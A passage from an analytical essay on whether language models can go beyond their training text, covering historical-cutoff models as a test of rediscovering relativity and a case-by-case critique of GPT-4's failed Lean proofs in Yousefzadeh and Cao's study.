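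The natural test is therefore to give the original model many attempts and the trained model one. If the original never succeeds, the training seems to have added something. The number of attempts has to be realistic, though, because a model that would need 10²¹ attempts to produce an answer has no useful ability to produce it.

The argument also overlooks that answers have parts. Suppose that a proof takes 60 steps and that the original model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a complete proof is about 1 in 10¹⁸, so no reward will ever reach it. A proof of 10 steps succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on short proofs raises the success rate per step to 95%, the long proof works about once in 22 attempts:

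$$0.5^{60}\approx 9\times10^{-19}\qquad\qquad 0.95^{60}\approx 0.046$$

Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but the example shows that reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems that it could not solve in practice before. It does not show that the solution contains a new concept, because every step of the long proof could be familiar and the model might only have become more reliable.

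### Context-directed extrapolation

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, propose that a model handles unfamiliar tasks by extrapolating from priors, the expectations it formed from its training text, and that the prompt determines which priors it uses. They call this context-directed extrapolation. A model that has had only pre-training needs worked examples in the prompt. After instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks described in words, a description of the task can replace these examples.

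When given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a pre-trained Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters answered 12. The examples in the prompt had directed it to add the two numbers and then add 1. Models can also learn an invented idiom from one definition. After being told that "winking at pringles" means indulging in frivolity, they can interpret new sentences that use the phrase. Bonial and colleagues regard this as good evidence against the view that models only parrot their training text, since the idiom can't have been in it.

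They also argue that models have an upper limit: on a scale from educational research that runs from remembering through understanding to applying, models don't reach applying. For example, a student who can explain what a verb is and recognise one has understood the idea, while a linguist who works out the parts of speech in an undescribed language has applied it. As evidence, they cite tests with altered assumptions, such as arithmetic in base nine, and a children's test about spotting a social blunder in a story. The best models scored 0.4 on the children's test, and children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. They also cite a finding that models get worse at continuing a repeated pattern of random tokens when those tokens are rare in the training text. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial add evidence from linguistics in *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to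 Solve Tasks*.

The dependence on rare tokens is the most persuasive part of the argument, because it ties success on a simple, abstract task to a measurable property of the training text. The evidence for the upper limit is weaker, since the social-blunder scores come from 2023 models. GPT-5 scored 0.48 on altered puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, which resemble Bonial and colleagues' example of a linguist at work. That score is modest, but higher than one would expect from a system that can't apply what it has learned.

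"Prior" is also a loose enough term to explain any result. A failure can be blamed on weak priors, and a success can be credited to a prompt that activated the right ones. Bonial and colleagues try to prevent this by saying what would count against their account, which is a model that keeps performing at the level of application when changes to the prompt explicitly rule out its training priors. Li's experiment with scrambled Lean names comes close. Three reasoning models showed no significant loss of accuracy, although recognising arithmetic under strange names may itself rely on a prior. It is hard to think of a change that would rule out every prior and still leave a solvable problem.

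One of their two predictions is that results will vary a lot on application tasks where the priors are weak. The other is that changes to a prompt that keep the task's meaning should matter more than changes that disrupt the cue for selecting priors. As worded, this seems backwards, because if performance depends on the cue, disrupting it should matter most.

They exclude agents, models with tools and hybrid systems from their claims. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the systems with the strongest results, such as GPT-5.4 writing Brainfuck with the help of Python. Their account is best read as describing a model answering from the prompt alone.

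### Models whose reading stops at a date

Concepts that people developed after a model's training text was written can't be in that text, so they can be used to test whether the model can go beyond it. In *FIRESIDE CHAT* (IISc, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He proposed this as a test for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, and said in February 2026 that such a system was still a few years away. Later that year, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported his estimate as two to three years.

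It would be much cheaper to give an existing model a historical problem with the names removed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment that shows why this may not work. A model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two theories was a reinterpretation of existing results, with a 50% chance of guessing right. Each case appeared 12 times under each condition:

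| Case | With names | Names replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% |

Without names, the model was guessing in every case except relativity, where the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identified the theory regardless of the letters used. Names also helped in the invented cases, which have no history to recall, so they probably convey useful meaning as well as triggering memories. Losing that meaning may explain part of the overall drop.

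Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't work either, because relativity is still in the model's weights however well it pretends. Some modern models are very good at pretending. *Chronologic* (2026) reports an error of 6.6 years for the recent model Kimi K3, compared with 12.6 years for talkie-1930, a chatbot trained on text from before 1931.

Several groups have trained models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on writing from before 1918 and lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and 80 billion tokens of training text. Economists and financial researchers had already built models with yearly cutoffs because they can't fairly test a forecasting method on events that appear in the model's training data.

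### Keeping later text out

The best-documented attempt is TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues describe in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from digitised books in Harvard's libraries. Scans of old books contain newer material, so they removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details. They also built the tokeniser from the old text alone, so that it had no modern vocabulary.

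Teaching the model to answer questions creates another leak, because developers usually use answers by people or models of today. Luo and colleagues took the answers from old documents instead. If p is the source passage, V(p) the words in it and A a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", a program accepted an answer y only if

$$\text{words}(y)\subseteq V(p)\cup A$$

It also rejected numbers that were not in the source and allowed small corrections for scanning errors. The questions were less strictly limited to old text. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them. After training on these, the historical model wrote questions for a much larger set, from which another language model selected 287,860 pairs. A modern model's biases could still influence the selection, though it seems unlikely that this would introduce much modern physics.

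To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how improbable the model found each description:

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\ln \pi_\theta(\text{event and year})}{\ln 2\times(\text{length in bytes})}$$

The historical models' surprise rose for events after their cutoffs, while surprise stayed fairly flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model. This is good evidence that the cutoff worked on average. It's weaker evidence that no later text got into the training data, since the data could include a few later facts and surprise would still be high for most events. If only 0.001% of 54 billion tokens were later text, that would be 540,000 tokens, enough for several short textbooks.

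Known leaks suggest that later text getting into historical training data is a serious risk. Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, could name the US president in 1936. According to 张, its developers, Nick Levine and colleagues, found that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. 张 also mentions wrong dates and digitisation errors in the sources. A smaller model of nineteenth-century London sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google".

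### What the historical models have achieved

None of the historical models in these accounts has rediscovered relativity or quantum theory. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained only on text written before 1900. He prompted it with descriptions of observations that physicists of the time could have made, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta.

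On Freeborn's account, the phrase would count as a concept only if the model could use it. Light quanta explain why brighter light releases more electrons without giving each one more energy, and why bluer light gives each one more energy. 张 reports that the model's flashes of insight led nowhere and that it mostly imitated the phrasing of old texts. Hla had also given the model the thought experiment about a lift that Einstein used in developing general relativity. That makes its failure more telling, though it would also have made a success less impressive.

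These failures are still weak evidence about language models in general, because the historical models do poorly on much easier science. Luo and colleagues tested several on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Training text up to | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
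| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900, which appears to be Hla's model, does no better than chance on the harder questions. Some of these questions are unfair tests because they use modern terms or later discoveries, but the scores still suggest that the model is unlikely to reproduce Einstein's work. Qwen3-4B is about the same size and does far better. The historical models are limited mainly by a shortage of training text, and new writing can't add to the text that exists from 1911.

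The available text is also unsuitable for this purpose. TypewriterLM's corpus is in English, while much of the physics that Einstein worked from was in German. Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of the corpus, though the Harvard books also include science. A fair version of Hassabis's test would need the German journals, and probably mathematical training that used no material from after 1911.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, expects failure for a deeper reason. Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction from them. Zahavy accepts that a language model could do the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it is structurally incapable of the jump. There were too few observations for general relativity to be a generalisation from data, and axioms can't be deduced because deduction starts from them. That leaves abduction, which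 means proposing a hypothesis that would explain the evidence. Zahavy thinks AI would need a simulated physical world to do this.

The claim about scarce data is convincing, but it doesn't follow that language models can't make the jump. Ord describes abduction as a search for a simple hypothesis that fits the evidence, and a system can search by proposing many hypotheses and testing them. Much of general relativity was also in print by 1911. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, Riemann had described curved spaces in the 1850s, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. If a model succeeded, a critic could therefore say that it had recombined existing ideas, as a critic could with calculus.

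That reply would be difficult to make about one prediction, the amount by which the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight. In 1911, Einstein calculated it as 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory gives about 1.75, roughly double. A model trained on everything written up to the end of 1911 would have to contradict Einstein's published number to get the right one.

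## GPT-4's failed proofs and the argument from missing formal text

The day after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said that a network that compresses text well enough learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", and through it something about the world. Yousefzadeh and Cao doubted this and tested the claim by looking for very easy statements in elementary mathematics that GPT-4 could not prove in Lean. Other researchers, by contrast, were giving GPT-4 harder and harder problems, sometimes prompting it more than 100 times before it produced a correct proof.

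GPT-4 is several generations old, so its failures are a poor guide to current models. They are still worth examining closely because Yousefzadeh and Cao attribute them to missing formal text, and readers can check this explanation case by case.

### Asking what GPT-4 could have read

Their method, source criticism, comes from the study of documents. Before relying on a chronicle, a historian asks which earlier texts its writer had. If the writer copied an account of a battle from another chronicle, the two accounts count as only one piece of evidence. Similarly, a correct proof is weak evidence of mathematical understanding if the model was trained on that proof.

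OpenAI kept GPT-4's training text secret, so Yousefzadeh and Cao inferred what it might contain. The developers of GPT-f, an earlier theorem prover, had disclosed that they used 300 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with mathematical text and code from GitHub, arXiv and Math StackExchange. Common Crawl had since grown to 3.1 billion pages. GPT-4's developers could have used all of this, including the Mathlib library, as well as private documents and proofs that experts wrote for training. Users may also have supplied proofs, since anyone who pastes one into GPT-4 to have the wording polished gives OpenAI a copy.

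Yousefzadeh and Cao then chose simple lemmas for which a Google search found no Lean proof. They gave GPT-4 each statement in Lean, so that it could not fail by mistranslating the question. They published five cases, selected from a larger pool of easy problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve.

### The five cases

| Case | The statement in words | What GPT-4 tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Every natural number is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, or is greater than 6 | Splitting the number into cases |
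| 2 | Every natural number is less than 5, is 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, or is greater than 9 | Splitting into cases, with a lemma that n + 1 is greater than 0 |
| 3 | No natural number has 27 as its square | Comparing the number with the square root of 27 |
| 4 | For positive numbers with c ≤ b ≤ a and x ≤ y ≤ z, x/c + y/a + z/b ≤ x/a + y/b + z/c | Comparing the fractions one pair at a time |
| 5 | One particular expression is less than another, which is at most 0, so its square is larger | Squaring both sides and keeping the direction of the inequality |

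**Case 1.** GPT-4's proof used the terms `nat.cases_on` and `or.inl rfl`. Yousefzadeh and Cao searched Google for both together and got six results, all official Lean documents. One document defines the days of the week as a type and numbers them from 1 to 7. Yousefzadeh and Cao suggest that GPT-4 matched the list in the lemma to this list of days, which looks similar but doesn't help with the proof. They also call `nat.cases_on` imaginary, because GPT-4 used it without defining it.

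That last point is wrong. GPT-4 was writing Lean 3, the version before the current one. According to Lean's *Inductive Types*, the textbook chapter with the weekday example, Lean automatically generates `cases_on` for inductive types, including the natural numbers. The confusion may come from the same chapter, which defines the short name `cases_on` for weekdays because Lean does not make it available by default.

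The explanation from weekdays is also weaker than it looks, because `nat.cases_on` and `or.inl rfl` are a sensible way to start this proof whether or not the writer has ever seen the page about weekdays. `nat.cases_on` splits a natural number into two cases, zero and one more than some natural number. In the zero case, `or.inl rfl` proves the first alternative, x = 0. Splitting repeatedly would eventually finish the proof.

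In current Lean there is a much shorter way:

```lean
example (x : ℕ) : x = 0 ∨ x = 1 ∨ x = 2 ∨ x = 3 ∨
    x = 4 ∨ x = 5 ∨ x = 6 ∨ 6 < x := by
  omega
```

The tactic `omega` solves problems about whole numbers that involve only addition, multiplication by constants and comparisons. It assumes that the lemma is false, which means that x is at most 6 but isn't any of the numbers from 0 to 6. Since x isn't 0, it is at least 1. Since it isn't 1, it is at least 2, and so on up to 7, which contradicts x ≤ 6. The Lean community's *Automation* lists equalities, inequalities and their negations among the facts that `omega` can use, and `omega` splits "or" statements by itself.

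A writer who doesn't know the word `omega` therefore has to prove case 1 by splitting the cases by hand, instead of using a one-word proof. GPT-4's failure may therefore reflect its Lean vocabulary more than its knowledge of numbers. Answering `omega` would also have been poor evidence that it understood numbers. It is less certain that the one-word proof would have worked in 2023. Lean 3 had an `omega` too, but mathlib's *tactic.omega.main* warns that it may fail when a fraction or other real number satisfies the negated statement, as 0.5 does here. Lean's vocabulary also keeps changing. The August release notes (Lean, 2026) describe improvements that let a newer tactic, `lia`, replace `omega` in more cases.

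**Case 2.** The same word proves this lemma by the same reasoning. But GPT-4 changed its approach and used `nat.zero_lt_succ`, the lemma that adding 1 to a natural number gives a number greater than 0. That is true but does little to prove this lemma. Yousefzadeh and Cao searched for `exact nat.zero_lt_succ` and found four results, all official proofs, including two about the harmonic series and one about power series. They concluded that GPT-4 had no good example to follow and picked a lemma it had seen in similar-looking places.

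The change of approach is some evidence for Yousefzadeh and Cao's view, because anyone who understood why case 1 is true would see that case 2 needs the same argument. However, they show only one attempt at each case, and GPT-4 chooses its tokens partly at random, so two attempts at case 1 might have differed just as much.

**Case 3.** In words, this lemma needs only the familiar observation that 27 lies between 5² and 6². The three-line Lean proof given earlier checks the numbers from 0 to 5 separately, but the library also has a lemma that does most of the work:

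```lean
import Mathlib

example (x : ℕ) (h : x ^ 2 = 27) : False :=
  Nat.not_exists_sq' (m := 5) (by norm_num) (by norm_num) ⟨x, h⟩
```

The lemma `Nat.not_exists_sq'` is the general fact that no square lies strictly between m² and (m + 1)², which came up in the forum thread about 2. Its full proof is in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Sqrt*. The two uses of `norm_num` check that 25 < 27 and 27 < 36, and `⟨x, h⟩` supplies x as the square root that the lemma rules out.

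GPT-4 defined y as the square root of 27 in the natural numbers. It tried to prove that y² < 27, and then that y < x and x < y + 1 + 1. Yousefzadeh and Cao write that this "goes nowhere near proving the theorem", which seems too harsh. GPT-4 had a workable plan but could not carry it out in Lean. Lean's square root for natural numbers rounds down, so if GPT-4 was using that function, y is 5 and y² < 27 is true. The other two inequalities also follow from x² = 27, and they place x strictly between 5 and 7. That leaves only 6, whose square is 36. The library's own proof is very similar, but it shows that x < y + 1, which leaves no possible value for x.

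Yousefzadeh and Cao then made the problem easier by adding the assumption that x is at least 6. GPT-4 proved 36 ≤ x², replaced x² with 27 to get 36 ≤ 27, and turned to a lemma called `not_le_of_lt`. They object that this lemma can't produce a contradiction, because it says that if a < b then b ≥ a is false. No library could contain that lemma, because 27 < 36 and 36 ≥ 27 are both true. The real one, in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Order.Defs.PartialOrder*, says that if a < b then b ≤ a is false. With a = 27 and b = 36, it says that 36 ≤ 27 is false, which is just what the proof needs:

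```lean
example (x : ℕ) (h₁ : x ^ 2 = 27) (h₂ : 6 ≤ x) : False := by
  have h₃ : 36 ≤ x ^ 2 := by nlinarith
  rw [h₁] at h₃
  exact not_le_of_gt (by norm_num) h₃
```

This version follows GPT-4's plan but uses the name `not_le_of_gt` because Mathlib deprecated `not_le_of_lt` in May 2025. GPT-4 chose the right lemma, though its own proof may still have failed, perhaps because it gave the lemma the wrong arguments.

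**Case 4.** Here GPT-4's mathematics was wrong. It planned to prove three inequalities and add them up:

$$\frac{x}{c}\le\frac{x}{a},\qquad \frac{y}{a}\le\frac{y}{b},\qquad \frac{z}{b}\le\frac{z}{c}$$

The last two are true, because dividing a positive number by something smaller gives a larger result. By the same rule, x/c ≤ x/a is false whenever c is smaller than a. If c = 1, a = 3 and x = 1, it says that 1 is at most 1/3. A correct proof has to let the gains on the larger numbers outweigh the loss on x. The right side minus the left side is

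$$(y-x)\Big(\frac1b-\frac1a\Big)+(z-x)\Big(\frac1c-\frac1b\Big)$$

and none of the four brackets is negative.

GPT-4 also mishandled one of the true steps. To prove y/a ≤ y/b it needed b ≤ a, which it had already written down under the name `h₂b`. Instead it cited a combination of two facts that gives c ≤ a. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025), in *Thinking Machines*, ask whether language models keep track of the changing list of variables, assumptions and goals in a proof, and argue that their trouble with formal mathematics goes beyond a shortage of data. This slip fits that concern, because the concept was familiar and the necessary fact was only a few lines up.

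**Case 5.** The two expressions in the lemma are long, but all that matters is that p is less than q and q is at most 0. Then p² is greater than q², because

$$p^2-q^2=(q-p)(-p-q)$$

and both brackets are positive. For example, −3 is less than −2 and 9 is greater than 4. Yousefzadeh and Cao say that one line of Lean is enough.

GPT-4 first tried to prove that −(2x + 9) is at least 0, but the lemma assumes that x is at least −1/2, which makes −(2x + 9) at most −8. GPT-4 then squared both sides and added a comment in English saying that the inequality keeps its direction because both sides are non-positive. Squaring reverses the inequality in that case. A search found no page containing both library lemmas used in the proof, so Yousefzadeh and Cao conclude that GPT-4 had come up with a "novel and wrong answer by itself".

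### June and October

OpenAI's model also changed while Yousefzadeh and Cao were studying it. They put the same questions to GPT-4 in June and October 2023:

| Theorem | June 2023 | October 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2^t − 3t)t / 4^t ≤ 1/12 for every real t | Declined to try | A partial proof |
| If x ≠ y, then (x − y)² > 0 | A wrong proof | A correct proof at the first prompt |

In June, GPT-4 explained that the first theorem might need calculus, which Lean's library didn't fully cover, and a great deal of effort. In fact it needs no calculus. If u stands for t/2^t, the left side is u − 3u², and

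$$\frac1{12}-(u-3u^2)=3\Big(u-\frac16\Big)^2$$

which is never negative. For the second theorem, GPT-4 used `pow_pos`, a lemma about powers of positive numbers, although x − y is negative when x is the smaller number. It made the same mistake when Yousefzadeh and Cao changed the assumption to x − y ≠ 0.

They present this comparison as evidence against GPT-4's description of itself as a fixed model. They suggest that new proofs kept reaching it, perhaps through users' prompts or through extra modules that look up sources matching the question. If so, a researcher who finally gets a proof from GPT-4 may just be receiving one that someone else supplied.

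The comparison makes it likely that something had changed. GPT-4 also gave two different dates for the end of its training data. In June it gave September 2021, and in another answer it gave January 2022. A model's statements about its own training are generated text and need the same scrutiny as its other output, but an update to the model or its instructions by OpenAI would naturally give different dates. The comparison doesn't show what the change was. Further training on other mathematics could have made GPT-4 better at proofs in general, and with only a few questions, luck could explain some of the difference. To support their explanation, Yousefzadeh and Cao would need to find the proof of (x − y)² > 0 in a source that reached GPT-4 between June and October.

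### The argument and three ways to read it

From the five cases, Yousefzadeh and Cao argue roughly as follows:

1. GPT-4's training text contained no formal proofs of these lemmas.
2. It did contain the concepts, such as natural numbers, squares and inequalities.
3. GPT-4 failed to prove the lemmas.
4. So the failures were cases of textual extrapolation, not conceptual extrapolation.

The same paper concludes that GPT-4's ability lies in reproducing, rephrasing and polishing proofs, "and not in grasping mathematical concepts". At first sight this contradicts the argument. If GPT-4 never grasped what a square is, it seems odd to say that its trouble with 27 was not conceptual. Whether there is a contradiction depends on what it means for a concept to be familiar, and the paper leaves room for three meanings:

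- **In the data:** the training text explained the concept, whatever the model learned from it.
- **Learned, but not in Lean:** the model had the concept and could not express it in a formal proof.
- **Text patterns only:** the model had learned which words and symbols go together, and had no concept behind them.

If "familiar" only means that the concept was in the data, there is no contradiction. GPT-4 could have been trained on a thousand explanations of squares without learning the concept. Conceptual extrapolation, as defined here, also depends only on what the training text supplied, so the conclusion in step 4 is correct in this sense. But then it only describes the training text and doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed.

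Yousefzadeh and Cao attribute the failures to the "unavailability of those proofs in formal language". This explanation fits a model that had learned the concept but not enough Lean. It also fits a model that had learned only text patterns, which would succeed when it had a proof to copy and fail when it didn't. In the second case, the lack of understanding would contribute as much to the failures as the lack of text, because a model that understood squares and knew Lean reasonably well could have written the proof about 27 without having seen it.

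Yousefzadeh and Cao lean towards the view that GPT-4 relies on patterns in text, but they also cite a result that doesn't fit the strictest version of that view. In a test called Skill-Mix, researchers asked for short texts that combined several unrelated skills, such as using a metaphor and explaining some everyday physics. Suitable answers were unlikely to exist in any training text, but GPT-4 sometimes produced them, though only when the number of skills was small.

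### Was the formal text really missing?

A Google search is a weak test of what undisclosed training data contains. Yousefzadeh and Cao themselves list users' prompts, licensed material and proofs that experts wrote for training as possible sources, and Google can't search any of them. Even for public Lean code, Google's coverage is probably poor. `exact nat.zero_lt_succ` is an ordinary phrase in Lean 3, so the four results probably mean that Google had indexed only a small part of the code on GitHub.

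The search also has a timing problem, because it covered the web of 2023, while GPT-4's training data ended in 2021 or early 2022. It could therefore miss a proof that was in the training data but was deleted before 2023, or find one from late 2022 that was too late to be in it.

A more serious problem is that the search looked for proofs of the exact lemmas. As the earlier comparison of renamed proofs showed, a copy with different names can share almost no wording with the original. For case 3, mathlib, the Lean 3 library, already contained a very useful piece of formal text, the lemma about consecutive squares. mathlib's *feat(data/nat/sqrt): add simple inequality lemmas and "no middle square"*, from around 2020 or 2021, seems to have introduced the lemma and recommends it as an easy way to prove that a given number is not a square. GPT-4 had probably been trained on it, since Yousefzadeh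 and Cao assume that the whole library was available for training.

In case 3, GPT-4 probably lacked a Lean proof about 27 but had a general result that reduces the problem to checking 25 < 27 < 36. It failed to find or use that result. This agrees with Yousefzadeh and Cao's view that theorem proving largely consists of retrieving the right lemma, but weakens their claim that missing formal text caused the failure.

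The premise about concepts is much more likely to be true. School algebra covers everything in the five cases, and GPT-4's training text almost certainly included it.

### What the failures can show

In all five published cases, GPT-4 failed and a Google search found no proof. These cases can't show that the lack of an online proof caused the failures, because Yousefzadeh and Cao don't report how often GPT-4 succeeded, or how it did on similar lemmas whose proofs were online. They say that the theorems GPT-4 proved reliably seem to be ones with published formal proofs, but they don't list those theorems.

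Suppose 100 easy lemmas have Lean proofs online and 100 equally easy ones don't. If GPT-4 fails to prove 80 in each group, the published proofs make no difference. If it fails on 10 in the first group and 80 in the second, they make a large difference. In both cases, someone who looks only at the second group can easily pick five striking failures from the 80.

GPT-4 also had to write a complete proof without running it, a restriction few people who write Lean would accept. The people in the forum thread about 2 could test each version and read the error messages. An error message might have been enough to fix the simplified version of case 3, but would have helped less with case 4, where the plan was wrong.

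Yousefzadeh and Cao did not ask GPT-4 for the proofs in ordinary words. If it could explain why 27 is not a square, its failure in Lean would be a failure to express something it could otherwise prove. If it could not, a shortage of Lean text in its training data would be a poor explanation. Without that comparison, the five cases can't show whether GPT-4 lacked knowledge of Lean or of the mathematics.

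The failed proofs contain some hints, which differ from case to case. In case 3, GPT-4 had a reasonable plan but got lost in the details, which suggests that Lean was the obstacle. Case 1 may be similar, since its opening terms were relevant. Cases 4 and 5 look like conceptual failures. GPT-4 relied first on a false rule about dividing by a larger number, then on a false rule about squaring negative numbers. It stated the second rule in an English comment, and many algebra textbooks explain the correct rule in English, so a shortage of Lean proofs hardly explains the mistake.

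Cases 4 and 5 are the paper's best evidence that GPT-4 hadn't properly grasped the concepts, and the hardest to reconcile with the claim that its failures were only textual. Another possible explanation is that writing in a difficult language makes a model worse at everything else, as it does for people. Asking GPT-4 the same question in English would have tested this.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

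The same researchers later made part of the missing comparison with a newer model. In *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad*, Yousefzadeh and colleagues broke their Lean proofs of 13 olympiad problems into 1,329 lemmas. All but 22 of these came from problems without a public Lean proof at the time. They gave each lemma to OpenAI's o3-mini and judged its explanation in words separately from its Lean proof. With up to ten rounds of error messages from Lean, the results were:

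| | Share of the 1,329 lemmas |
| --- | --- |
| Correct proof in words | 75.5% |
| Correct proof in Lean | 23.8% |

So for at least half of the lemmas, o3-mini could give a correct proof in words but not in Lean. Most of its errors were also in using Lean. About three quarters of its final attempts had a minor error, such as calling the right lemma with the wrong arguments, and 47% misused Lean's procedures or library. Only 20% took a wrong approach to the mathematics. Many of o3-mini's failures, though not all, therefore fit the description of having the concept but lacking the Lean to express it.

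It would be risky to assume the same of GPT-4, a much older model. People are also more likely than Lean to accept a flawed proof. An earlier report credited GPT-4 with a correct proof in words of a 2022 olympiad problem, but when Yousefzadeh and colleagues wrote out the formal proof, they found that GPT-4's proof was missing a crucial step. Even a correct proof in words may be a copy, since prose proofs are far more common online than formal ones.

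A full experiment would test all eight combinations of three factors: whether the concept is familiar, whether the training text contains formal proofs about it, and whether the question asks for a proof in words or in Lean. Researchers would need a model whose training text they control, which rules out GPT-4. They could start from an open model and invent the unfamiliar concepts, such as a made-up operation on pairs of numbers, and define them in each question. They would then train the model further on Lean proofs about a random selection of all the concepts, familiar and invented.

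Those added proofs should be about other lemmas, never the ones in the test. Otherwise a correct answer could be plain copying. The researchers should also remove prose proofs of the test lemmas, so that the questions in words are equally new. The two explanations of GPT-4's failures then predict different results:

| Concept | Related Lean proofs in training | If the model learns concepts but needs Lean examples | If the model has text patterns only |
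| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Yes | Succeeds in words and in Lean | Succeeds only when a light change to a known proof is enough |
| Familiar | No | Succeeds in words, fails in Lean | Usually fails in both |
| Unfamiliar | Yes | Can use the definition in words, and perhaps in Lean | Succeeds in Lean only by changing a known proof, fails in words |
| Unfamiliar | No | May manage in words, fails in Lean | Fails in both |

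The second row is the situation that Yousefzadeh and Cao describe. Let s(c, f, q) be the share of lemmas a model proves, where c is the type of concept, f says whether related formal proofs were in training, and q is the form of the question. Two differences matter most:

$$\text{effect of formal text}=s(\text{familiar, yes, Lean})-s(\text{familiar, no, Lean})$$

$$\text{language gap}=s(\text{familiar, no, words})-s(\text{familiar, no, Lean})$$

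If the language gap and the effect of formal text are both large, the model understood the concepts but didn't know enough Lean. If the language gap is close to zero because the model also fails in words, Lean was not the main obstacle. If formal text has a large effect but the model still fails in words, that would suggest it was adapting nearby proofs. Tests with unfamiliar concepts show how much the result depends on the model having met the concept before. If a model has seen an invented operation only in Lean and then reasons correctly about it in English, it has learned something from the formal text that is not tied to the text's wording.

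Each lemma would need several attempts, some with a proof checker and some without, because a checker helps more with wrong names and arguments than with false mathematics. The experiment would also need far more than five lemmas, because if the true success rate is 50%, the standard error of a rate measured on five lemmas is about 22 percentage points. With 200 lemmas in each combination, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a gap like the one between o3-mini's proofs in words and in Lean.

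## What happened once models had formal text and a proof checker

The history of theorem provers since 2023 is a rough version of that experiment. Developers have given models far more Lean text, ways to search Mathlib, error messages from Lean and rewards for accepted proofs. If a lack of formal text held GPT-4 back, supplying that text should raise scores even when it contains no new mathematics. This is hard to test because developers usually make several of these changes at once, and most of them also give the model practice or extra attempts.

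### More formal text

One way to add Lean text without adding mathematics is to make it out of existing proofs. Yin and Gao (2025), in *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs*, did this with Mathlib. Their system, LeanNavigator, starts from a proof such as this one:

```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) : a * b * c = b * (a * c) := by
  rw [mul_comm a b]
  rw [mul_assoc]
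```

The first step swaps a and b, which leaves the goal b * a * c = b * (a * c). That goal is also a theorem, and the last line alone proves it. LeanNavigator also tries up to 200 other steps from a goal. Whenever a chain of steps ends in a finished proof, the goals along the way become new theorems, each with its own proof.

Yin and Gao's new text contained 4.7 million theorems and a billion tokens. ReProver, an earlier Lean prover, had trained on 57 million tokens. The model that Yin and Gao trained on the new text did better than ReProver on two test sets. Since the new theorems contain hardly any mathematics that Mathlib lacked, this is good evidence that provers had too little Lean text to learn from. The evidence is weaker than it could be because the two provers probably differ in more than their training data.

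Autoformalisation, the machine translation of informal mathematics into a formal language, produces more varied text. Leang and colleagues used it to make much of the training text for Pythagoras-Prover:

1. A model translates a prose problem into a Lean statement.
2. A model translates the statement back into prose, and the system discards it if the two versions disagree.
3. An existing prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, makes two attempts at a proof.
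4. Lean checks both attempts, and the example joins the training text if at least one passes.

Of 852,641 statements, 28% received an accepted proof. For many of the failures, language models then wrote simpler problems aimed at the step that went wrong, and 79% of those problems received a proof.

After training on this and other material, the Pythagoras-Prover model with 4 billion parameters proved 86.1% of the MiniF2F test problems within 32 attempts each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, proved 82.4%. The Pythagoras-Prover model with 32 billion parameters proved 89.8%, slightly more than the 88.1% proved by the prover that had written many of its training proofs.

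However, the added text gave the model practice in solving competition problems as well as in writing Lean, because where there was room, the training examples included the chain of reasoning that led to the proof. A higher score after such training can't show which kind of practice the model had needed.

### Looking up lemmas

Even when a prover's approach is right, it may not produce the Mathlib name of the lemma it needs. Yin and Gao describe a version of ReProver that turns the current goal into an embedding, searches for the possible steps with the nearest embeddings, and gives them to the language model along with the goal.

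Leang and colleagues' error counts give a rough idea of how much a search like this could help. They sorted the errors in the proofs that Lean rejected:

| Error | Share |
| --- | --- |
| A tactic failed on its goal | 30.0% |
| The proof used a field that an object doesn't have | 15.2% |
| The proof left a goal unfinished | 14.7% |
| Two types didn't match, such as natural numbers and integers | 11.6% |
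| The proof used an unknown name | 10.8% |
| Lean couldn't infer a required property | 8.0% |
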